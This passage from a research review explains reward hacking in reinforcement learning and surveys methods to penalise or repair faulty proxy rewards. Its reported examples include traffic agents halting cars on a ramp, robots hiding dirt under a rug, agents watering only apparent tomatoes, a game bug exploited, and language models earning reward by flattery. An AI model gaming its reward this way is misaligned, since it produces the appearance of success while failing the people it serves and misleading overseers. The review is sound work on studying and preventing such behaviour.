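- **An ontological error** measures the same aim in a different way, such as using average speed instead of journey time.
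- **A scope error** measures only part of the task. A city that monitors speed only on highways may push the traffic onto local streets.

Researchers trained agents with neural networks of different sizes and checked whether the true reward fell as the networks grew. The largest networks were between a hundred and ten thousand times the size of the smallest.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | Kind | Did the true reward fall? |
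|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Uses speed instead of journey time | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| Pandemic | Penalises harm to health too little | Misweighting | No |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
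| River Raid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No |
| River Raid | Rewards survival without shooting | Ontological | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes, gradually |

In the traffic task with the speed proxy, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a highway. Agents with small networks merged these cars into traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp. This let the many cars already on the highway drive faster, so average speed rose, but the people on the ramp never completed their commutes. A designer extrapolating from the smaller networks would have expected steady improvement.

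Finer control and longer training also mattered. Giving the traffic agent finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed about the same. In River Raid, a game about flying a plane up a river, longer training on the misweighted proxy eventually lowered the true reward, although larger networks had not.

In most cases the proxy returns had a strong positive correlation with the true returns, even among the trajectories of agents that were hacking the proxies, so the proxies were not obviously bad. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing them with a trusted policy, but every detector performed close to chance on at least one task.

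The insulin result depends on whose view of the task is treated as the true reward. The larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin, and they counted as failures because the true reward was the cost of treatment. A later study of the same simulator, described below, made health the true reward and cost the proxy.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of why the true return can rise and then fall. A policy's expected return is the reward for each step multiplied by how often the policy takes it, summed over all steps. The achievable combinations of frequencies form a many-sided solid with the non-random policies at its corners. Training moves the policy through this solid in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, which at first usually raises the true return too. When the policy reaches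 the surface, it has to change direction and move along it, which may lower the true return.

This also explains why a small error in the reward often has no effect on the agent's behaviour, while a slightly larger one changes it sharply. The agent ends at the same corner until the error passes a threshold, then jumps to another. A larger network may also reach corners that a smaller one can't.

In small simulated environments with randomly generated rewards, the true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. This figure excludes experiments in which the true return fell from the start, so the other experiments weren't all harmless. The researchers also developed a rule for stopping training early and proved that it avoids the fall that follows a rise.

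### Staying close to familiar behaviour

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) assume that designers choose a proxy because it works for the behaviour they have in mind. They represent this behaviour by a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is r-correlated if its rewards and the true rewards have a correlation of r > 0 over the steps the base policy takes. Reward hacking occurs when an agent that optimises such a proxy gets a lower true return than the base policy.

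Suppose, as a made-up example, that a robot finds some dirt and has three options.

| Action | True reward | Proxy reward | How often the base policy does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Remove it | 1 | 1 | 49% |
| Hide it under a rug | 0 | 2 | 1% |

The correlation is 0.92 because the base policy hardly ever hides dirt. An agent that optimises the proxy always hides it and gets a true reward of zero, compared with 0.49 for the base policy.

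Laidlaw and colleagues derive a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The agent maximises

proxy return − σ√(1 − r²) × √χ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. The χ² divergence measures how far the agent's behaviour is from the base policy's:

χ² = sum of (agent's frequency)² / (base policy's frequency) − 1

The sum runs over all combinations of state and action. A weaker correlation makes the penalty larger. In the example, the multiplier σ√(1 − r²) is about 0.2. Always hiding the dirt has a χ² of 99 and scores 2 − 0.2 × 9.9 ≈ 0.03. Always removing it has a χ² of about 1 and scores 0.8, while the base policy scores 0.51, so the order is now correct.

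The best policy under the penalised score removes the dirt about 92% of the time and hides it the other 8%. The penalty doesn't stop the cheating completely, but the true reward rises from 0.49 to 0.92.

The penalty comes from a theorem that gives a lower limit on the true improvement over the base policy. For the policy of always removing the dirt, the limit is 0.30 and the true improvement is 0.51. The theorem doesn't cover agents that take steps the base policy never takes. In some environments, the limit can't rise above zero even though a better policy exists, so the agent has no provably safe way to improve.

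Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on three of the tasks from Pan and colleagues, as well as a chatbot and a small tomato-watering game. For the chatbot, a large reward model provided the true reward and a smaller one provided the proxy. The table gives the median true return, where higher is better.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Usual penalty (KL on actions) | χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
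|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the agent hacked the proxy in every task. With the χ² penalty, it gained about 86% of the possible improvement in the insulin task but only 11% in the pandemic task. These results use the best penalty strength, which the researchers chose using the true reward, so a designer who doesn't know the true reward would probably do worse. The chatbot has no figure in the last column because, with enough training, it could hack the larger reward model too.

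The usual penalty compares the probabilities of actions in each state, while the χ² penalty here compares how often the agent ends up in each situation. For a chatbot that writes a single answer, the two are equivalent. Over many steps, however, small changes in those probabilities add up. An agent with a 0.1% chance per step of leaving a safe state has a 63% chance of leaving within 1,000 steps, and at 0.2% per step, the chance is 86%. In the insulin task, giving slightly less insulin each time led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a broad class of penalties on action probabilities can't guarantee an improvement in every environment.

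The penalties also differ in how strongly they discourage rare behaviour. If the base policy uses a trick once in a million times, a policy that always uses it has a KL divergence of about 14 and a √χ² of about 1,000.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how a KL penalty can fail because it penalises rare behaviour only weakly. Suppose errors make the chance of a reward above t equal to 1/t², which falls slowly as t grows. An agent can raise the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a million to 1%, which adds at least 10 to its average reward for a KL divergence of about 0.08. It can gain as much by raising the chance of a reward above a million to one in 100,000, for a divergence of only 0.00015. The agent can therefore get as much proxy reward as it likes by seeking ever rarer errors, while hardly changing its behaviour, and the true reward need not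 improve.

The opposite holds if large errors are rare enough and unrelated to true quality. If true quality also has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets it rise without limit. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found their scores mostly consistent with large errors being this rare. But they doubt that real errors are unrelated to quality. For example, a flattering answer may earn extra reward because it is less honest.

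*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) returns to the same five tasks. It trains the agent to do as well as possible under the worst reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. This gives a similar penalty but a tighter guarantee. For a policy of always removing the dirt, the guarantee would be 0.36 instead of 0.30.

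Their agents had better worst-case returns than those trained with the earlier method, and roughly similar true returns. The first result is unsurprising, since they trained for the worst case. More usefully, they found that the earlier method's agents still took steps the base policy never took, because the network that estimates the divergence had too little training. Training it for longer greatly reduced the problem, so part of the weakness was in the implementation, not the theory.

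### Penalising the exploit itself

A designer who knows how an agent cheats can penalise the cheating directly. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tested this with a robot in a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty. The robot can carry dirt to a bin, one load at a time, or cover it with a rug. The proxy reward is a sensor's count of the squares that don't look dirty, up to 24. The true reward is the number of loads delivered to the bin.

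An agent trained on the sensor's count reached 23 and delivered nothing. To fix this, Osei subtracted 2 each time the robot covered dirt, and 2 if it was still carrying a load at the end. The new agent also scored 23, but it delivered two loads and covered no dirt. It ended the episode holding a third load, which the sensor still misread.

The penalty works because of an exact relationship. Every dirty square that disappears from the sensor's view is either a delivery or a case of cheating, so over an episode

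increase in proxy = true reward + number of cheats

If the number of cheats can't exceed K, the true reward is at least the increase in the proxy minus K. Osei did not test such a hard limit. The reported figures for the original agent are slightly inconsistent, because a count of 23 means that three dirty squares disappeared, while the check of the equation lists only two.

Subtracting 1 per cheat would turn the proxy into the true reward, and subtracting 2 gives the true reward minus the number of cheats. The agent never sees the true reward directly, but the designer has in effect written it down by listing every way to cheat. This is possible in a small grid with two exploits, but in the traffic task the designer would first have had to think of parking cars on the ramp as an exploit.

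The experiment used one fixed layout. The penalised agent trained for 300 more episodes than the original, and half of each of its training batches came from demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the penalty alone.

### When is a gap harmless?

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* calls a reward function misspecified only if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the best available policy. By this standard, a gap does no harm if the proxy still ranks the best policy first. One way to be sure of this is to compare the size of the errors with the best policy's lead in true return. If the best policy leads by 3 and the proxy's value for each return is off by at most 1, the best policy still leads by at least 1 under the proxy.

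The harm also depends on whether the error makes a reward too high or too low. Exaggerating the penalty for a crash does little damage if the car can avoid crashing anyway, while exaggerating the reward for a bad action attracts the agent to it. The same paper argues that most known cases of reward hacking involve rewards that are too high, so correcting the reward at a few steps may be enough. But only differences between rewards affect the agent's choices, so a proxy that underrates all the good actions can do the same harm as one that overrates a bad one.

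A proxy can measure the wrong thing and still work. In River Raid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for surviving without shooting, although the true reward was the game's score, which players usually earn by destroying enemies. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also earn points, so their true scores went up. However, some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive forever without shooting. The proxy was harmless only for agents that hadn't found the bug, so a designer would have to check the proxy again after any change that helps an agent explore.

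## Can further advice repair a faulty reward function?

Even a faulty reward function usually contains a lot of information about what its author wanted, so a designer who finds a fault doesn't have to throw the function away. But it is hard to work out which parts to trust.

### Treating the reward function as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward function as evidence about the true one. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The robot behaves well when she tests it on maps of grass and dirt, but later it encounters lava. Alice never thought of lava, so her reward function doesn't penalise it, and a robot that optimises the function as written may drive straight in.

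Inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. Let w be one possible set of true weights. Let φ̃ be the average feature totals, such as squares of grass crossed, of the behaviour that Alice's reward function produces on her own maps. Then

P(w | Alice's function, her maps) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

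P(w) is the probability of w before Alice wrote anything, and β measures how good a designer she is. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward function she could have written. The weights w therefore become more probable if Alice's function does well under w compared with the alternatives.

Suppose Alice's function sends the robot along six squares of dirt, although a four-square route with two squares of grass is available. Each move reduces the reward by 1, and the robot considers it equally likely that grass carries an extra penalty of 3 per square or none. If grass is penalized, the long route is worth −6 and the short one −10. If it isn't, they are worth −6 and −4. With β = 1 and only these two routes, Alice would pick the long one 98% of the time if grass is penalized and 12% of the time if it isn't. After seeing the long route, the robot raises its probability that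 grass is penalized from 50% to 89%.

Neither route crosses lava, so Alice's choice is equally likely whether lava is deadly, harmless or valuable. The robot learns about grass but remains uncertain about lava.

To act on this uncertainty, the robot samples reward functions from the posterior and chooses the trajectory with the best worst case:

maximise over trajectories ξ: the minimum over sampled w of w · φ(ξ)

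If a square of lava might be worth −10, 0 or 10, the robot treats it as −10 and drives around it. If it averaged the three values, it would get 0 and might drive in.

On test maps with 5% lava, robots that planned this way entered lava less often than robots that took the reward function literally. This was true even when no feature identified lava and the robot had only raw sensor readings. Both kinds of robot did worse when the designer's reward depended on a classifier that had to label every square as grass, dirt or target. The literal robots did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target. For inverse reward design, the difficulty was explaining behaviour planned from the classifier's labels, which are not a weighted sum of the sensor readings.

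The same caution would keep the robot away from a pot of gold. Inverse reward design also requires that its candidate reward functions include one close to the true reward, and that the original reward function worked in its original setting. The traffic reward that led cars to stop on the ramp failed on the road it was written for, so inverse reward design would infer from the stopped cars that the designer wanted them there.

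*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) uses the same kind of inference to look for failures before the robot is deployed. The robot proposes the environment in which a new reward function from the designer would be most informative, and the designer writes one that works there. In a study with 14 robotics experts, this led to fewer driving violations than testing on random or crowded roads. Some of the most informative roads looked easy, such as a nearly empty one with two other cars. Others led to near misses that broke none of the study's seven rules, so a search for violations would not have found those roads.

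This still requires someone who can write reward functions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* instead asks people to choose between two reward functions. Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, object that the person must fully understand how each component affects behaviour. Few advisors probably could, since over half of Booth and colleagues' trained participants approved a reward function that failed in some layout.

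### Marking what went wrong

ITERS, a method from Gajcin and colleagues, requires only that the advisor recognise bad behaviour. It trains an agent for a while, then shows the advisor the agent's ten highest-scoring trajectories. The advisor marks any stretch they dislike and can give a reason: a feature such as speed, an action such as turning, or a rule such as "more than five orders in a week".

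The program then makes 10,000 variations of each marked stretch, keeping whatever the reason mentions and randomising the rest. A neural network learns to predict how often the advisor has marked a given stretch, and the agent continues training on

original reward − λ × predicted number of marks

The paper writes the term with a plus sign but describes it as a penalty. The penalty grows if the agent repeats the behaviour and the advisor marks it again. Unlike potential-based shaping, this term is meant to change which policy is best.

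| Task | What the original reward left out | Marked stretches needed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 grid | A cost for turning, so the agent turned on the spot forever | 3 |
| Highway | A cost for changing lanes | 123 |
| Shop inventory | The cost of deliveries | 4.3 |

With the best λ for each task, the agents eventually performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward or, on the highway, changed lanes about as rarely. But the best λ ranged from 0.1 to 2 across tasks, and Gajcin and colleagues found it by trying several values. On the highway, values of 0.5 and 1 had too little effect within 50 rounds. In the grid, 0.2 worked more slowly than 0.1, perhaps because the larger value also penalised good behaviour.

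A program supplied the marks and reasons, so the study doesn't show whether people would give reasons that generalise well. Suppose an advisor marks three quick lane changes and gives the car's sideways position as the reason. The program randomises everything else, including the other cars, so the penalty will apply even when the car swerves to avoid a crash. The penalty also depends on the last few steps, which the agent may not remember. In the inventory task, the agent sees only its current stock, so it can't tell whether it is about to place its fifth order of the week or its sixth.

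### Learning a correction from comparisons

An advisor who can't say what went wrong may still be able to say which of two attempts was better. Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), the method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, uses such comparisons to learn a correction g for each step:

repaired reward = original reward + g(s, a, s′)

The correction g starts at zero. In each round, PBRR trains an agent on the current reward and has the advisor compare the agent's trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. It then refits g to all the comparisons so far.

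Suppose a robot can take four routes, and the reference policy always takes B.

| Route | Original reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 8 |

The agent takes A, but the advisor prefers B. The correction could raise B above 5, but the agent would then always take B and never try anything better. If the correction lowers A below 2 instead, the agent moves on to C, which is twice as good as B.

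PBRR's loss favours lowering A:

Loss = preference loss + λ₁ × average of (g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)²) + λ₂ × average of g(preferred τ)²

The preference loss is the usual cross-entropy loss, applied to the repaired reward. For pairs that the original reward function ranked correctly, the λ₁ term penalizes changes to either trajectory's reward. For pairs it ranked wrongly, the λ₂ term penalizes changes only to the preferred trajectory's reward. Raising B by 4 would therefore add 16λ₂ to the loss for that pair, while lowering A by 4 would add nothing. Both λ values shrink as correctly ranked pairs accumulate, so enough contrary evidence can still raise a reward.

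This bias works well when the faulty rewards are too high, but it can also stop the repair early. Once the agent takes C, the advisor prefers C to B and the original reward function also ranks C above B, so PBRR makes no correction and the agent never tries D.

### What PBRR guarantees

One version of PBRR guards against missing D. It keeps track of which policies could still be best given the answers so far, and sometimes compares the two about which it is most uncertain instead of the agent and the reference policy. For this version, the paper proves that, ignoring logarithmic factors,

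total regret after T rounds ≤ constant × C₁ × √T

Regret here is how far the two compared policies fall short of the best one, on average. C₁ is at least 1 and sets how readily the method keeps its usual pair. The limit on average regret per round falls as 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The theorem has several conditions:

- A trajectory's true return must be a weighted sum of known features.
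- The advisor's answers must follow the Bradley–Terry model, based on return.
- The designer must know upper limits on the size of the weights and the features.

If the designer doesn't know how the environment works, the bound also grows with the number of states and actions.

None of this covers the main experiments, which set C₁ to zero and always compared the agent with the reference policy, because finding the most uncertain pair is impractical in large tasks. For that version, the paper proves the weaker result that if the agent's policy stays the same from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. An agent that is optimal under the repaired reward has zero regret under it, so the repaired reward never ranks the agent's trajectories below the reference policy's. If the repaired reward also agrees with all the advisor's answers, then the advisor never ranks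 the agent's trajectories lower either.

This proof requires the advisor to answer without error, base the answers on regret, and compare every trajectory the agent might produce with every trajectory from the reference policy. The experiments don't meet these conditions either, because their simulated advisor made random errors and compared returns rather than regret.

### How well the repairs worked

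The researchers tested PBRR on three of Pan and colleagues' tasks and a small tomato-watering game.

| Task | Fault in the original reward | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | Imitates real governments | 6,241 |
| Insulin | Rewards low cost instead of health | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller | 1,521 |
| Traffic | Rewards speed instead of short journeys | Imitates a few runs of a human-like driving model | 361 |
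| Tomatoes | Counts tomatoes that only look watered | Waters some of the tomatoes | 361 |

They compared it with five alternatives. One kept the original reward and penalised the agent for straying from the reference policy. Two learned a reward function from scratch, one with this penalty and one without. The other two learned a correction with the ordinary preference loss, again with and without the penalty.

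After two rounds, PBRR was well ahead of all five alternatives in every task except traffic, where it matched learning from scratch. It eventually outperformed the reference policy in all four tasks. With nine runs per method, PBRR was significantly better than each alternative in at least one round, except in traffic, and no alternative was significantly better than PBRR once the comparisons had begun. Being significantly better in just one round is a lenient test, but PBRR's average was also at least as high as every alternative's from the second round onwards.

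The reference policy doesn't have to be good, because its main purpose is to provide a contrast. A randomly initialised one worked about as well. The extra terms in the loss mattered more. Without them, the correction in the tomato game gave high rewards to whatever the reference policy did, and the agent stopped looking for other tomatoes.

The repairs did not always last when the researchers trained new agents on the repaired rewards for longer than during the repair. Performance held up in the traffic task and improved in the pandemic task, but it eventually deteriorated in the insulin task.

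A program made all the comparisons using the true reward. In the Bradley–Terry model, an advisor comparing two trajectories whose returns differ by 10 picks the better one more than 99.99% of the time, and the returns of insulin trajectories can probably differ by much more than that. A doctor comparing two blood sugar records, each with 1,920 time steps, would surely make more mistakes. The researchers tested noisier answers only in the tomato game. Slightly more noise had no effect, but performance fell when they doubled the noise setting, which lowers a 90% chance of a correct answer to 75%.

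The number of comparisons is also a problem. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed about five seconds to compare clips of one or two seconds. At that rate, a single round of the pandemic task would take almost nine hours. A person could save time by ranking the round's 158 trajectories, which takes about 1,000 comparisons if their answers are consistent, but nobody has tested this with PBRR.

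### Repair or start again?

Repair takes less feedback when the original reward function is mostly right. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* gives an extreme example in which one overrated option outranks the best of n options. The paper's method, PBRR, needs one comparison to find the best option, while comparing random pairs takes n/2 on average.

*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) provides more practical evidence. Its method also learns a correction, mainly for simulated robots, but uses the ordinary loss and compares the agent's own attempts. When 10% of the answers were wrong, robots that started from a hand-written reward pressed a button successfully 99% of the time, compared with 16% for those that learned from scratch. With 15% wrong answers, the figures were 46% and 2%. With a tenth as many comparisons, success fell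 below 60% for robots that learned from scratch but stayed at 85% or more for those that started from a reward written by a person or a language model.

Five volunteers also taught a simulated robot to open a window, using 400 comparisons. Starting from a simple reward for moving the hand towards the object again led to faster learning and more success. However, the screen showed each clip's total reward, so the volunteers may have relied on that instead of their own judgement.

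This method was one of PBRR's weaker competitors in the tomato game. The original reward sent the agent straight to a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered. The method learned its correction by comparing the agent's attempts with one another, so it learned only about the few tomatoes on the way there. Cao and colleagues probably had better results because their starting rewards usually led the robot towards the real goal.

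Repair also requires someone to supply the original reward function, and PBRR needs a reference policy. If the original is uninformative, starting again may be better. PBRR failed to reach near-optimal performance in the tomato game when it started from a random reward function.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) repair the rewards of language models without asking for new comparisons. They reconstruct a reward function from how a model's answers changed during fine-tuning and split it into features. They then remove or penalise features that are unusually active in known examples of reward hacking. This reduced hacking while keeping the model's other abilities within 3% of their original level, but someone must already have recognised the hacking.

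### Faults that more comparisons can't fix

A correction can use only the information that the reward function receives. If two trajectories have the same recorded states and actions, every correction gives them the same return, whatever the advisor answers. PBRR can use anything in the state, including things the designer left out of the original reward. But if the state doesn't record a patient's pain, more comparisons won't make the reward function account for the pain of an injection.

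More advice can strengthen a mistake. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) considers a robot that can measure its distance from a laptop but not from a person. If people steer it away from a person, it usually finds that none of the reward functions available to it explains their behaviour well, which is a useful warning. But if the person is standing near the laptop, the robot may conclude that people want it to avoid the laptop, and similar demonstrations make it more confident in that conclusion.

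When the reward function lacks a feature, the advisor has to teach it. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), a person guides the robot from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak, for example from beside a laptop to the far end of the table. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) has people teach one feature at a time before the robot learns how much weight to give each one. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) has the robot explain which features the advice left unclear and ask for demonstrations about them, and *Asking Smarter Questions* uses comparisons for the same purpose. These last two methods start from a given set of features, so they can't ask about a feature outside that set.

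Comparisons also can't correct for an advisor who consistently misjudges what they see. The simulated advisor in the tomato game had accurate information about which tomatoes were watered, but a person watching the agent stand at the sprinkler might believe they all were and prefer that trajectory. The original reward function would also rank that trajectory higher, so PBRR would count the pair as correctly ranked and discourage any correction. Further comparisons like this would leave the fault in place until someone checked whether the tomatoes had really been watered.
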